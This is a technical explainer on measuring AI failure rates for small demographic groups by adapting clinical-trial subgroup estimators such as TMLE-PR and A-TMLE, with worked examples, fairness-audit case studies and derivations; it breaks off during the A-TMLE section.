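# Estimating AI failure rates for small demographic groups with targeted maximum likelihood estimators from clinical trials

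## Why failure rates for small groups are hard to measure

An AI model can work well on average and still fail one group of users much more often than the rest. To check for this, evaluators group their test results by race, sex, age, dialect or another demographic attribute and calculate the model's failure rate for each group. Researchers call this disaggregated evaluation. A group that makes up one or two percent of users usually makes up about the same share of the test cases, and a failure rate calculated from so few cases can be far from the true rate.

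The same problem arises in clinical trials. A trial big enough to show that a drug works may include only a few hundred patients from a given minority, too few to show how well it works for them. *Improving the Efficiency of Subgroup Analysis in Randomized Controlled Trials with TMLE* (Qiu, Nance et al., 2026) proposes two estimators (recipes for turning data into an estimate) that make the result for such a subgroup more precise by using data from the trial's other participants. Both estimate a treatment effect, meaning the difference a drug makes. A failure rate is a different kind of quantity, so the gain in precision may not carry over.

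### What counts as a failure

Measuring a failure rate requires deciding what counts as a failure. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested Rufus, the shopping chatbot in Amazon's app, with questions that software had rewritten into several dialects of English. On a jacket's product page, Rufus answered correctly when asked in standard American English whether the jacket was machine washable. When asked in African American English ("this here jacket machine washable?"), it returned links to other jackets. An evaluator would score that reply as a failure, but the standard has to fit the chatbot's use. Harvey and colleagues point out that refusing to answer a direct question is poor service from a shopping chatbot but may be good practice for a tutoring chatbot instructed not to give away the answer.

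Classifiers, which sort cases into categories, fail in more clear-cut ways. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical hospital model that scores each patient's risk of coming back within 30 days of discharge and refers high scorers to extra care. A patient who scores low and then comes back is a false negative, someone who needed the extra care and did not get it. The false negative rate is based only on patients who came back, so its sample is smaller than the full dataset.

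Let Y be 1 if a case, meaning one interaction with the model, ends in failure (the defined error or harm) and 0 otherwise. Let S be 1 if the case comes from the group of interest and 0 otherwise. The group's failure rate is then E[Y | S=1], the average of Y over its cases. Let W be the evaluator's other measurements of a case, such as its topic or length, and let p be the group's share of all cases.

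### Fourteen failures in 200 conversations

Suppose evaluators grade 10,000 chatbot conversations. Of these, 200 come from a small group, so the group's share, p, is 0.02, and 14 of the 200 are failures. The direct estimate, which uses only the group's cases, is 14/200, or 7.0%.

Another 200 conversations from the same group would probably have given a different count of failures. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically change from one sample to the next. For a failure rate, it is the square root of the rate times one minus the rate, divided by the number of cases. With a 7% failure rate in 200 conversations, that is √(0.07 × 0.93 / 200), or 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 3.5% to 10.5%. A company that had promised to keep failures under 5% could not tell from this interval whether it had done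 so for this group.

More data narrows the confidence interval slowly, because halving the standard error takes four times as many cases. To get the interval down to one percentage point either side of 7%, the evaluators would need about 2,500 conversations from the group. If they graded conversations as they came in, they would have to grade about 125,000 to find that many.

Even the interval of 3.5% to 10.5% may be unreliable. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, and the actual share is called its coverage. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, checked coverage by simulation. They drew true success rates at random between 0 and 1, generated many small test sets from each, and counted how often the usual interval contained the true rate. With 100 cases per test set, the nominal 95% intervals did so only 92.5% of the time. The formula is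 least accurate for rates near 0% or 100%. A group with no observed failures, even in only six conversations, gets a standard error of zero and therefore an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the model never fails for that group.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula that avoids this problem, or a simple Bayesian interval. For 14 failures in 200, the Wilson interval runs from 4.2% to 11.4%. This is slightly higher than the usual interval but about as wide, so it corrects the coverage but leaves the evaluators about as uncertain as before.

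### How quickly groups shrink

Two hundred cases is a comfortable number compared with what many groups get, because evaluators have good reason to combine attributes. NPL (2025), Britain's National Physical Laboratory, tested the face-search software that police use with the Police National Database. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*, the false positive rate, which concerns people whom the search results wrongly include, was 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Splitting the Black subjects by sex changed the picture: 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. An evaluator who had stopped at race would have assigned the same 5.5% to two groups whose rates differ by a factor of about 25. (The police are due to get a new national service with a different algorithm, for which the Home Office's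 *Summary* (2025) reports settings with no significant demographic variation.)

Groups shrink with each attribute used to define them. Herlihy and colleagues use records of diabetes patients, with an evaluation set of 5,000 people. Of these, 2,689 are female, 620 are female and over 80, and only 6 are female, over 80 and Hispanic. Combining sex, age band and race or ethnicity gives 32 groups, of which 8 have fewer than 10 people and nearly half have fewer than 25. In a group of six, one more or one fewer failure changes the failure rate by about 17 percentage points. Evaluators commonly drop groups this small or merge them into an "other" category, so the results don't show harms specific to those groups.

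Some failure rates are even harder to measure in small groups because they use only some of the patients. A missed-case rate, for example, uses only those who have the condition. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) built an artificial benchmark for auditing clinical risk models, with 12,000 simulated patients for each of 16 diseases. Half of the groups had about 308 test patients or fewer, and the smallest combined group, uninsured Black patients, had 30. The smallest of the five racial groups had about nine test patients with the condition, and the smallest group by race and insurance had three.

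Tests on groups this small can detect very large gaps but are more likely to miss smaller ones. When Roy and colleagues compared patients from more and less deprived areas, the largest gap in error rates averaged 54 points and was statistically significant in all 16 diseases, even though the smallest group had only about seven patients with the condition. Between age groups, the largest gap averaged 11 points and was significant in none of the 16 diseases. Roy and colleagues estimated that the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more in that comparison. A nonsignificant result like this may mean only that the sample was too small, and readers can't tell whether it was if an audit reports only "no significant difference".

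### What an overall audit misses

*Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) examines whether a regulator could check only the overall failure rate, using a large enough sample, instead of checking each group. The regulator wants a failure rate below 5%. An auditor draws 400 cases at random and passes the system if 11 or fewer are failures, the largest count at which the auditor can be 97.5% confident that the true overall rate is under the limit. The system fails in 15% of cases from a group that makes up 1% of all cases, which is three times the limit, and in 2% of cases from everyone else.

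The overall rate is then 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 15%, or 2.13%, and the system passes with probability 0.849. Raising the sample to 1,600 cases makes a pass practically certain, because the overall rate is below 5% and a larger sample estimates it more precisely.

A sample of 400 contains about four cases from a group that makes up 1% of traffic. If all four went well, the same confidence rule would still allow a true failure rate of 60% for the group. deVadoss concludes that such an audit gives no evidence about the group, which is hard to dispute at these numbers. To have an 80% chance of certifying the group when its true failure rate is an acceptable 2%, the auditor needs 312 cases from it. That requires a total sample of 31,200 cases, or 15,600 if the group makes up 2% of traffic, as in the running example.

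The rates in this calculation are assumed, not measured on a real system, and the figure of 31,200 applies only if the auditor takes cases as they come. An auditor who can identify the group's members beforehand needs only 312 cases, and no statistical method improves on that approach where it is feasible. It is often infeasible because the platform may learn who belongs to the group only afterwards, the group may produce too few conversations, or each conversation may take an expert an hour to grade.

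### Bias, variance and the temptation to borrow

When evaluators can't collect more cases from a small group, they can still use cases from everyone else to estimate the group's failure rate. This is called borrowing, and whether it makes the estimate more accurate depends on two kinds of error. Variance is the spread of an estimate over repeated samples, and bias is the distance between the average of those estimates and the true value. Mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. The direct estimate, which uses only the group's own cases, has no bias, so all its error is variance, which grows as the group shrinks.

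Suppose that the other 9,800 conversations in the running example contain 294 failures, a rate of 3.0%. Full pooling ignores group membership and takes the rate over all 10,000 conversations, which is 3.1% with a standard error of 0.17 points. The interval is narrow, from 2.7% to 3.4%, but it is for the overall rate rather than the group's rate. The difference between the pooled rate and the group's true rate is the borrowing bias, and more data of the same kind will not reduce it.

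Partial borrowing is a compromise between the direct and the pooled estimate. The crudest version averages the two, which here gives 5.0%. The table shows the typical error of each option (the root mean squared error, in percentage points) for two possible true failure rates in the group, with everyone else at 3%.

| True failure rate in the group | Direct estimate | Halfway | Full pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
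| 4% | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 7% | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.9 |

Borrowing helps a good deal if the group's failure rate is close to everyone else's, but if it is four points higher, the evaluators would have done better with their 200 conversations alone. Roughly, full pooling beats the direct estimate when the borrowing bias is smaller than the direct estimate's standard error. The evaluators cannot know that bias without knowing the group's true failure rate, which is what they set out to measure.

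The ODYSSEY trial compared HIV treatment based on the drug dolutegravir with standard treatment in 707 children weighing at least 14 kg and 85 smaller children. Before any results were known, Turner, Turkova and colleagues (2022, *Borrowing information across patient subgroups in clinical trials*) asked 13 specialists how much weight the larger children's data should have in the estimate for the smaller ones. Pooling by sample size would have given the larger children's data about 90% of the weight, but the specialists' median answer was 78%.

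Turner and colleagues tried the method on made-up results in which the new regimen failed 7 points more often than standard treatment among the smaller children and 2 points less often among the larger ones. The direct estimate for the smaller children was 7 points, with an interval from −10 to 24. Full pooling gave −1 (−6 to 4). With the specialists' weight, the estimate was 0.22 × 7 + 0.78 × (−2), or about 0 (−8 to 8).

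Under the trial's rule, the new regimen counts as no worse if the upper end of the interval is below 10 points. The partly borrowed estimate meets this rule, but the direct estimate does not. When Turner and colleagues tried each specialist's own weight in turn, the most cautious weight gave an upper end of 12, so the regimen no longer met the rule. The conclusion depended on a judgement about how alike the two sets of children are, and data from 85 children could do little to test it.

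### From shrinkage to TMLE

Trial statisticians have borrowed in this way since at least 1990. Qiu and colleagues trace the practice to Davis and Leffingwell, who applied empirical Bayes that year. Empirical Bayes methods use the data to decide how far to pull extreme subgroup results toward the overall one. This pulling is called shrinkage. Dixon and Simon, in *Bayesian subset analysis* and a 1992 paper, shrank the differences between subgroups' treatment effects toward zero. Their key assumption is exchangeability, meaning that before seeing the data, nobody has a definite reason to expect the drug to work differently in one particular subgroup.

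That assumption is often doubtful for AI failures. Harvey and colleagues note that filters for harmful content disproportionately remove text by and about minorities from training data, which is a reason to expect in advance that a model will serve speakers of a minority dialect worse. Shrinking their failure rate toward the average would then hide part of the disparity the evaluators were looking for.

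Shrinkage toward an average also ignores what the evaluators know about each case. An outcome regression uses this information to predict failure from the features of the case, the group and, in a trial, the treatment arm. If the AI model often fails on medical questions for everybody and the group asks many of them, an outcome regression fitted on all 10,000 conversations will predict a higher failure rate for the group than for the rest, even before it accounts for the group's own failures. Cases from outside the group cannot reveal a difference that remains when the features are the same, such as a turn of phrase that only the group uses and the AI model misinterprets. Herlihy and colleagues' structured regression is one way to combine these predictions with shrinkage.

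Targeted maximum likelihood estimation (TMLE), which van der Laan and Rubin introduced in 2006, also starts from an outcome regression. In the targeting step, the analyst adjusts the regression's predictions to fit the observed outcomes in the way that matters for the one quantity of interest. A regression that predicts well overall can still give a biased estimate of that quantity, and the targeting step is meant to remove the bias. *Targeted maximum likelihood estimation for a binary treatment* (Luque‐Fernandez, Schomaker and colleagues, 2018) gives a worked introduction.

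Targeting reduces bias on average, but it can make the estimate from a single sample worse. In their tutorial, Luque‐Fernandez and colleagues simulated a comparison of two cancer treatments whose true difference in one-year mortality was 19.3 percentage points, and they deliberately left a relevant term out of their models. In their illustrative sample, the regression alone gave an estimate of 20.4 points, and the targeting step moved it to 22.1. Over 1,000 repeated samples, the targeted estimates averaged 19.9.

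TMLE calculates its standard error from the influence function, which gives each case's contribution to the estimator's error in large samples. For the direct estimate, this function is (S/p) × (Y − E[Y | S=1]). If we use the observed 7% in place of the true rate, each failed conversation from the group contributes 0.93/0.02, or 46.5, and each successful one contributes −0.07/0.02, or −3.5. The other 9,800 conversations contribute zero. Dividing the variance of these 10,000 numbers by 10,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.8 points, the same as before.

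Borrowing is meant to make use of those 9,800 zeros. Qiu and colleagues borrow in two ways. TMLE with pooled regression (TMLE-PR) fits the outcome regression on everyone but targets only the subgroup. Adaptive TMLE (A-TMLE) makes a pooled estimate and subtracts an estimate of the borrowing bias.

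## How the two trial estimators borrow from outside a subgroup

TMLE-PR and A-TMLE both need two randomly assigned arms to compare, such as a drug and a placebo. In the running example, suppose the platform has an old and a new version of its chatbot and picks one at random to handle each conversation. Each version happens to get exactly half of the group's conversations and half of everyone else's. The failures are as follows.

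| | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 9 of 100 (9%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | −4 points |
| Everyone else | 245 of 4,900 (5%) | 49 of 4,900 (1%) | −4 points |

The group's difference has a standard error of 3.6 points and a 95% interval from −11 to 3, so the evaluators can't tell whether the new version helps the group. The same difference among everyone else has a standard error of 0.3 points.

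### The target and its influence function

Besides S, W and Y, each case now has a variable A, which is 1 if the new version answered and 0 if the old one did. Group membership must be fixed before assignment so it can't depend on which version a user got. In the trial that Qiu and colleagues reanalysed, Y recorded whether a patient had a major cardiac event by a set date. They assumed for simplicity that no patient dropped out.

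The target, E[Y1 − Y0 | S=1], is the average difference, within the group (S=1), between the outcome a case would have under the new version (Y1) and the outcome it would have under the old one (Y0). Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same case. But because the version is assigned at random, the group's cases in the new arm are a random sample of all its cases, so their average outcome estimates the group's average Y1.

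The outcome regression, Q(s, w, a), is the expected failure rate of cases with membership s and features w in arm a. The target, Ψ, is the average of Q(1, W, 1) − Q(1, W, 0) over the group's cases. To estimate it, the analyst predicts the failure rate of each of these cases under both versions and averages the differences.

With equal arms, the influence function is

(S/p) × [Q(1, W, 1) − Q(1, W, 0) − Ψ] ± 2 × (S/p) × [Y − Q(1, W, A)]

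As in the direct estimate's influence function, the factor S/p is 1/p, or 50, for the group's cases and zero for all others. The first bracket is the predicted effect for a case with these features, minus the group's average effect. The last bracket is the residual, the actual outcome minus the predicted failure rate. The 2 has a plus sign in the new arm and a minus sign in the old one, because an unexpected failure counts against the version that produced it. The 2 is one divided by the probability of assignment. Each arm contains only half of the group's cases, so each residual counts twice to represent all of them.

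In an observational study, where nobody controls the assignment, this multiplier can be far larger. In the cancer example that Luque‐Fernandez and colleagues simulated, some patients had a probability as low as 0.002 of getting radiotherapy alone, so the residual of such a patient would be multiplied by 500. In a trial with equal arms, the multiplier is at most 2. Randomization does not reduce the factor of 50 for the group's small size.

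Because S/p is zero for outsiders, their outcomes add nothing to the estimator's precision in very large samples. *Adaptive-TMLE for the Average Treatment Effect* (van der Laan, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about adding outside patients to a trial. Without further assumptions, an efficient estimator (one with the smallest possible large-sample variance) can ignore them. In samples of ordinary size, outsiders can still improve the predictions Q, and TMLE-PR uses them only for this.

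### TMLE-PR step by step

Suppose W records whether a question is medical. The group asked 80 medical questions and 120 others. By chance, the old version received 45 of the medical questions and the new version received 35. If medical questions are harder, the direct comparison of 9% with 5% is a little unfair to the old version.

The analyst first fits the outcome regression on all 10,000 conversations, with group membership as one of the predictors. Qiu and colleagues do this with Super Learner, which tries several prediction methods and, as they use it, keeps the one that does best on held-out data. The analyst then sets S to 1 and predicts the outcome for each of the group's 200 conversations under both versions. The left half of the table shows invented examples of these predictions.

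| Question | Old, predicted | New, predicted | Old, after targeting | New, after targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 16% | 12% | 16.7% | 11.5% |
| Other | 3% | 2% | 3.2% | 1.9% |

The predicted effect, averaged over the 80 medical and 120 other questions, is −2.2 points. An analyst who fitted the regression on the group alone would have to estimate the new version's failure rate on medical questions from 35 conversations. The remaining steps would be the same, and the result would be an ordinary subgroup-only TMLE.

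For the targeting step, the analyst computes what the TMLE literature calls a clever covariate, H. This is 1/p divided by the probability of assignment, with a plus sign in the new arm and a minus sign in the old one, so here it is +100 or −100. Using only the group's 200 conversations, the analyst then fits a logistic regression with a single unknown number, ε:

logit Q*(1, W, A) = logit Q(1, W, A) + ε × H

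The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and working on this scale keeps every prediction between 0 and 1. The original predictions stay in the formula as a fixed starting point. If they already fit the group well in the way that matters for the target, ε is close to zero.

The best-fitting ε makes the gap between observed and predicted failures the same in both arms. In the example, the original predictions add up to 5.5 failures for the new version, which had 5, and to 8.85 for the old version, which had 9. The fit gives an ε of about −0.0005, which lowers the predictions for the new version and raises those for the old one. The adjusted totals are 5.25 and 9.25, each a quarter of a failure too high, so the errors cancel when the analyst takes the difference.

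Averaging Q*(1, W, 1) − Q*(1, W, 0) over the group's conversations gives an estimate of −2.8 points. The analyst calculates the standard error as for the direct estimate, but with the new predictions in the influence function. If 4 of the new version's 5 failures and 7 of the old version's 9 were on medical questions, the standard error is 3.5 points and the 95% interval runs from −9.7 to 4.1.

The estimate moved from −4 to −2.8, mainly because it now adjusts for the old version's extra medical questions. The interval is hardly any narrower, because knowing that a question is medical helps only a little in predicting which conversations will fail. Better predictors would narrow it more. Without any features, the targeting step would return exactly −4, the same as the direct comparison, whatever the pooled regression predicted.

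### Why a wrong regression does little harm

A regression that learns mostly from outsiders may well be wrong about the group. TMLE-PR tolerates this because the analyst knows the assignment probability.

The error of a TMLE has two main parts. One is random noise, which the standard error measures. The other is a remainder, which could bias the estimate. For each arm, the remainder contains an average over the group of the product

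[(g − g₀) / g] × (Q − Q₀)

where g is the assignment probability that the analyst uses, g₀ is the true one, and Q − Q₀ is the error in the regression. In a trial g equals g₀, so the product is zero however wrong the regression is.

For example, suppose that the regression puts the group's failure rate under the new version 10 points too high. Group members in that arm will fail 10 points less often than predicted, on average. They make up half of the group and their residuals count twice, so the correction is −10 points, which removes the error. If the analyst wrongly believed that the assignment probability was 0.4, the residuals would count 2.5 times and the correction would be −12.5 points, leaving a bias of −2.5 points.

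Luque‐Fernandez and colleagues call an estimator double-robust if it approaches the true value in large samples whenever either the outcome model or the treatment model is right. Both models may be wrong in an observational study, but the treatment model in a randomized trial is right by design.

The remainder has one more term, which comes from estimating p, the group's share. This term is the product of the relative error in p and the error in the estimate itself. In the running example, these errors are typically about 7% and 3.5 points, so the term is about a quarter of a point. It shrinks faster than the standard error as the sample grows.

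This protection is against bias, but a poor regression still leaves large residuals and therefore a wide interval. A very flexible regression can also overfit, matching the quirks of the sample, which makes the residuals look smaller than they should. The usual remedy is cross-fitting, in which the analyst predicts each case with a model fitted on other cases.

### The pooled effect and the borrowing bias

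A-TMLE starts with a regression that omits group membership. Let Q̄(w, a) be the expected failure rate among all cases with features w in arm a. The pooled effect is the average of Q̄(W, 1) − Q̄(W, 0) over the group's cases, so it uses the group's mix of features but the failure rates of all cases. The borrowing bias is the pooled effect minus the group's true effect, Ψ.

To find a formula for this bias, let τ(W, a) be the group's failure rate minus everyone else's, among cases with features W in arm a. The pooled failure rate is an average of the two rates, weighted by the group's share Π(W) and everyone else's share Π(0|W). It therefore differs from the group's rate by everyone else's share of the gap:

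Q̄(W, a) = Q(1, W, a) − Π(0|W) × τ(W, a)

Randomization matters here because it makes the shares the same in both arms. If the group asks 8% of all medical questions, it asks 8% of those that go to each version, apart from chance variation. Subtracting the equation for the old arm from the equation for the new arm and averaging over the group gives

borrowing bias = E[Π(0|W) × {τ(W, 0) − τ(W, 1)} | S=1]

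The bias in the pooled effect depends only on the difference between τ(W, 0) and τ(W, 1). If the group's failure rate is higher than everyone else's by the same number of percentage points in both arms, the two terms cancel and the pooled effect is unbiased.

This is the situation in the running example if we leave the features aside. The group's failure rate is 4 points higher than everyone else's under both the old version (9% against 5%) and the new one (5% against 1%), so the borrowing bias is 0.98 × (4 − 4), or zero. The pooled failure rate falls from 254/5,000 (5.08%) to 54/5,000 (1.08%), a difference of −4 points, which is also the group's own change. The pooled comparison therefore gets the group's effect right, even though the group's overall failure rate is 7% and everyone else's is 3%.

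Now suppose the group's 14 failures had split evenly, 7 under each version. The group's overall failure rate would still be 7%, but the new version would no longer help it. The gap between the group and everyone else would be 2 points under the old version and 6 under the new one, so the borrowing bias would be 0.98 × (2 − 6), or −3.9 points. The pooled comparison would show an improvement of 3.9 points that the group did not get.

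The cancellation requires equal gaps in percentage points, and equal ratios are not enough. If the group failed twice as often as everyone else under both versions, its rates would be 10% and 2%, and the gaps would be 5 points and 1 point. The new version would cut the group's failure rate by 8 points, but the pooled comparison would show a cut of only about 4. A group that starts with a much higher failure rate often has more to gain or lose from a change, so analysts shouldn't assume the gaps are equal.

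van der Laan and colleagues derived the general form of this formula for the original A-TMLE, which combines a trial with records from ordinary medical care. In their version S is 1 for trial participants, and the shares can differ between arms because nobody randomized the outside patients. Often the outside records include only untreated patients. The treated arm then has no outsiders, its term drops out, and the bias is the average of Π(0|W, 0) × τ(W, 0), with nothing to cancel it. Any difference in how the outside doctors treat patients or record outcomes therefore biases the pooled estimate. Within a single trial, both arms contain outsiders in the same proportion, and everyone's outcomes come from the same procedures.

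### Two working models

To use the decomposition, the analyst has to estimate the pooled effect and the borrowing bias. A-TMLE does this with two working models, which are simple formulas chosen from the data. The model for the pooled effect comes from fitting

Y ≈ θ(W) + (A − ½) × effect(W)

where θ(W) is the average failure rate of cases with features W, whichever version they got. A case in the new arm should be half the effect above this average, and a case in the old arm half the effect below it. The model for the group's difference comes from fitting

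Y ≈ Q̄(W, A) + (S − Π(W)) × τ(W, A)

With a group share of 2%, a group member's expected failure rate is the pooled rate plus 0.98τ, and anyone else's is the pooled rate minus 0.02τ. Under the new version in the running example, the pooled rate is 1.08% and τ is 4 points, so the two rates are 5% and 1%, as in the table.

Qiu and colleagues choose both formulas with the Highly Adaptive Lasso. This method starts with a huge collection of step functions, each equal to 1 when a feature is above some threshold and 0 otherwise, and products of these steps. One step might be "the question is longer than 50 words", and a product might be "longer than 50 words and from a user over 60". The method fits a coefficient for each step and product while capping the sum of the coefficients' absolute sizes. The analyst usually chooses the cap by testing on held-out data. The cap forces most coefficients to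 zero, and the terms with nonzero coefficients make up the working model. The method allows for jumps, curves and interactions, and assumes only that the true function doesn't swing up and down without limit.

The collection of steps can be too large to compute with. For 10,000 cases and 11 continuous features, it could contain about 20 million steps. Qiu and colleagues therefore first use a rough screening to discard whole combinations of features, then run the full method on the remaining combinations.

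The model for τ needs a term for the arm. Without one, τ(W, 0) and τ(W, 1) would be identical, so the estimated borrowing bias would be exactly zero no matter how differently the new version affected the group. A lasso is likely to drop this term when the group is small, because a few hundred cases provide little evidence for keeping it. Qiu and colleagues therefore keep the term in the model by exempting its coefficient from the cap. They call this rule "somewhat unnatural" and would prefer a selection method aimed directly at differences in effect. It is still an important safeguard for small groups, because without it the estimator may assume that the difference an evaluator is looking for does not exist.

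Qiu and colleagues prove that, with equal arms, a model for τ with just a constant and an arm term gives the correct average borrowing bias in the whole population, even if τ varies with W in ways the model leaves out. The model's errors cancel out because least squares weights each case by Π(W) × Π(0|W), and the average in the borrowing-bias formula uses the same weights.

The pooled effect lacks this protection. Suppose the new version cuts failures by 4 points on medical questions and by 1 point on others, and that medical questions make up 10% of all conversations but 40% of the group's. The average effect is −1.3 points over all conversations and −2.2 over the group's. A working model with only a constant would wrongly give −1.3 for the group. Qiu and colleagues show that including the group's share, Π(W), as a term in the working model would remove this error.

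In practice, the analyst has to estimate Π(W), which can leave some error. This error is at most the typical error in the estimated share times the typical error in the effect model, divided by p. If those errors are half a percentage point and 2 points, the limit for a group making up 2% of cases is 0.005 × 0.02 / 0.02, or half a point. For a group making up 20% of cases, it is a tenth of that. Qiu and colleagues' published algorithm has no step that adds this term, but an analyst studying a small group with unusual features would have good reason to add it.

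### Targeting the coefficients and subtracting

Capping the coefficients pulls them towards zero, which biases both estimates. The original A-TMLE deals with this by refitting all the surviving coefficients without a cap. Qiu and colleagues make a smaller correction. They shift a model's coefficients together in a single direction, the one that removes the bias in the target. A regression of the residuals on one variable gives the size of the shift:

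ε = sum of (H × R) / sum of H²

R is a case's residual, and H is how much its prediction changes per unit of shift. This keeps more of the stability the cap provides than a full refit would.

For the borrowing bias, the analyst must also adjust the estimated share Π, because it appears in the formula. The algorithm alternates between adjusting Π and the coefficients. It stops when the average of the influence function over the sample is smaller than the standard error divided by the logarithm of the sample size. With 10,000 cases, this threshold is about a ninth of a standard error. The analyst then subtracts the estimated bias from the pooled effect and calculates the interval in the usual way.

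Knowing the assignment probabilities protects A-TMLE less fully than it protects TMLE-PR. The platform knows the probability that a conversation goes to the new version, but the analyst has to estimate from data how likely a medical question is to come from the group. Even in the favourable case that Qiu and colleagues work out for the bias estimate, the remainder is a product of errors in Π and errors in the pooled regression, divided by p. The remainder is small if either Π or the pooled regression is estimated accurately, but randomization alone doesn't make it zero.

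The running example also shows how much precision depends on the features. Without any features, the pooled effect is −4.0 points with a standard error of 0.34. If the evaluators knew the borrowing bias was zero, they could report an interval from −4.7 to −3.3, about a tenth as wide as the direct comparison's interval. But they have to estimate the bias as 0.98 × [(9 − 5) − (5 − 1)], and the 9 and the 5 that describe the group come from its own 200 conversations. Subtracting this estimate brings them back to the direct comparison, −4 points with a standard error of 3.6.

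Pooling and then correcting therefore gains nothing by itself. Qiu and colleagues say that the full trial can be used when the group's gap is the same in both arms. An evaluator doesn't know beforehand whether it is, so the compulsory arm term is used to check. Any gain must come from features that help to predict failures, or from describing how the effect and the bias vary across features with a simpler formula than the group's data alone would need. In their simulations, which had informative features, both estimators had smaller errors than methods that used only the subgroup's data.

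A-TMLE still has an advantage over older approaches such as "test-then-pool", in which analysts test whether the outside data differ and pool only if they find no significant difference. Small trials often lack the power to detect a difference that matters, and when the test does detect one, analysts discard all the outside data. van der Laan and colleagues argue that A-TMLE can gain precision even when the bias is large, as long as the bias follows a simple pattern.

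It is hard to tell from the final estimate whether the pattern is simple enough. *A Report Card, an Efficiency Map, and Selection-Aware Inference for Adaptive-TMLE* (Karim, 2026) proposes a way to audit the learned bias model in trials that add outside data. Its report card measures how well the model recovers the true difference between trial and outside patients, and splits the estimator's variance among its components. Karim also maps the conditions under which adding outside data helps or hurts.

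### Many subgroups at once

An audit usually covers many groups, which often overlap. A woman over 80 counts among women, people over 80 and women over 80. *Efficient Targeted Learning of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Multiple Subgroups* (Wei, Petersen and colleagues, 2022) adapts TMLE to target all such groups together. As in TMLE-PR, the outcome regression uses the whole sample, so each group's predictions draw on cases outside that group.

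Each group has its own clever covariate, which is zero for nonmembers. In each round of targeting, the analyst sums these covariates, giving the most weight to the groups whose predicted outcomes are furthest from the observed ones, and estimates a single coefficient for the sum. The analyst repeats this until the coefficient is close to zero. At that point the predictions have no remaining bias in any group, as measured by the weighted residuals. On a sample of 228,466 people, the full procedure took 925 seconds, while running TMLE on one group at a time took 1,441.

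Targeting the groups together also makes it easier to report intervals that hold for all of them at once. The diabetes data that Herlihy and colleagues used contained 32 combined groups. If an evaluator calculated a separate 95% interval for each group, one or two would miss the true value on average, even if every formula worked perfectly. Wei and colleagues construct simultaneous intervals, which are wide enough to contain all the true values in 95% of large samples. Their calculation accounts for the correlation between estimates for overlapping groups, so the intervals can be narrower than if each group were a separate study.

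Wei and colleagues designed their method for observational data, in which the analyst has to estimate each person's probability of treatment. In their main application, they used records from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to examine whether a gene variant that mimics the effect of statins lowers the risk of Alzheimer's disease more in some groups than in others. Without random assignment, the study design no longer makes the remainder vanish. Very small estimated probabilities can also make the targeting step unstable, and they rescale the combined covariate in each round partly to limit this.

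## What the same estimators do to a failure rate

An audit usually has to estimate a single rate, the share of a group's interactions that end in failure, rather than the difference between two arms that a trial estimates. Qiu and colleagues do not cover this case, so the derivations below are this report's own, based on the published formulas. They cover four designs: a fully graded audit analysed with TMLE-PR, the same audit analysed with A-TMLE, an audit in which evaluators grade a random sample of outputs, and an experiment that randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a model.

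What these estimators do depends on whether any of the outcomes that define the target are missing. In a trial, half of them are missing because each patient gets only one treatment, and the outcome regression predicts the missing ones. A fully graded audit has no missing outcomes to predict.

### TMLE-PR when every output is graded

For a single rate, the analyst fits the pooled regression as before, but makes only one prediction, Q(1, W), for each of the group's 200 conversations. The influence function is

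(S/p) × [Q(1, W) − E[Y | S=1]] + (S/p) × [Y − Q(1, W)]

The prediction is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This leaves (S/p) × (Y − E[Y | S=1]), the influence function of the direct estimate. In a trial with equal arms, the residual has a weight of two, so the predictions do not cancel and their quality matters.

The estimate also equals the direct estimate, whatever the sample size. With only one rate to estimate, the clever covariate H is 1/p, or 50, for each of the group's conversations. The logistic regression in the targeting step sets ε so that the sum of H × (Y − Q*) is zero. Since H is the same for all the group's conversations, their adjusted predictions must add up to the number of observed failures.

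Suppose that the pooled regression, which learns mostly from outsiders, predicts too few failures for the group.

| Question | Conversations | Predicted failure rate | After targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 80 | 10% | 13.4% |
| Other | 120 | 2% | 2.8% |
| Total failures | 200 | 10.4 | 14.0 |

The targeting step multiplies the predicted odds of failure by 1.39 in every conversation (ε is about 0.0066). The adjusted predictions then average 14/200, or 7.0%. If the regression had predicted a 30% failure rate for every conversation, the targeting step would have lowered every prediction to 7.0%. The standard error is 1.8 percentage points in both cases.

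An analyst who skipped the targeting step would report 10.4/200, or 5.2%. That estimate uses data from outside the group and may vary less from sample to sample, but nothing corrects any bias in it. With some regressions, skipping the step makes no difference. If the analyst fits an ordinary logistic regression on everyone and includes group membership with no cap on its coefficient, the group's predictions already add up to its observed failures. When every case in an audit is graded, a pooled regression can therefore give an estimate different from the group's observed failure rate only if it restricts how much the group may differ from everyone else.

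The same holds for rates that use only some of the cases. For a missed-case rate, S is 1 only for group members who have the condition, and the targeting step returns the observed share of them that the model missed. The same also holds for the gap between the group and everyone else, which is the difference between two direct estimates. In the running example, the gap is 4.0 points with a standard error of 1.8, and nearly all of that error comes from the group's 200 conversations.

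### A-TMLE when every output is graded

A-TMLE starts with a pooled estimate. For a single rate, this is the average over the group's cases of Q̄(W), the expected failure rate among all cases with features W. Let τ(W) be the group's failure rate minus everyone else's at those features. Since the pooled rate differs from the group's by everyone else's share of this gap,

borrowing bias = −E[Π(0|W) × τ(W) | S=1]

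In a randomized trial, any part of the gap that is the same in both arms cancels. A single failure rate has no second arm to subtract, so the group's whole difference in failure rate counts as bias. The closest published parallel is van der Laan and colleagues' analysis of trials that add only untreated outside patients, where the bias also has only one term.

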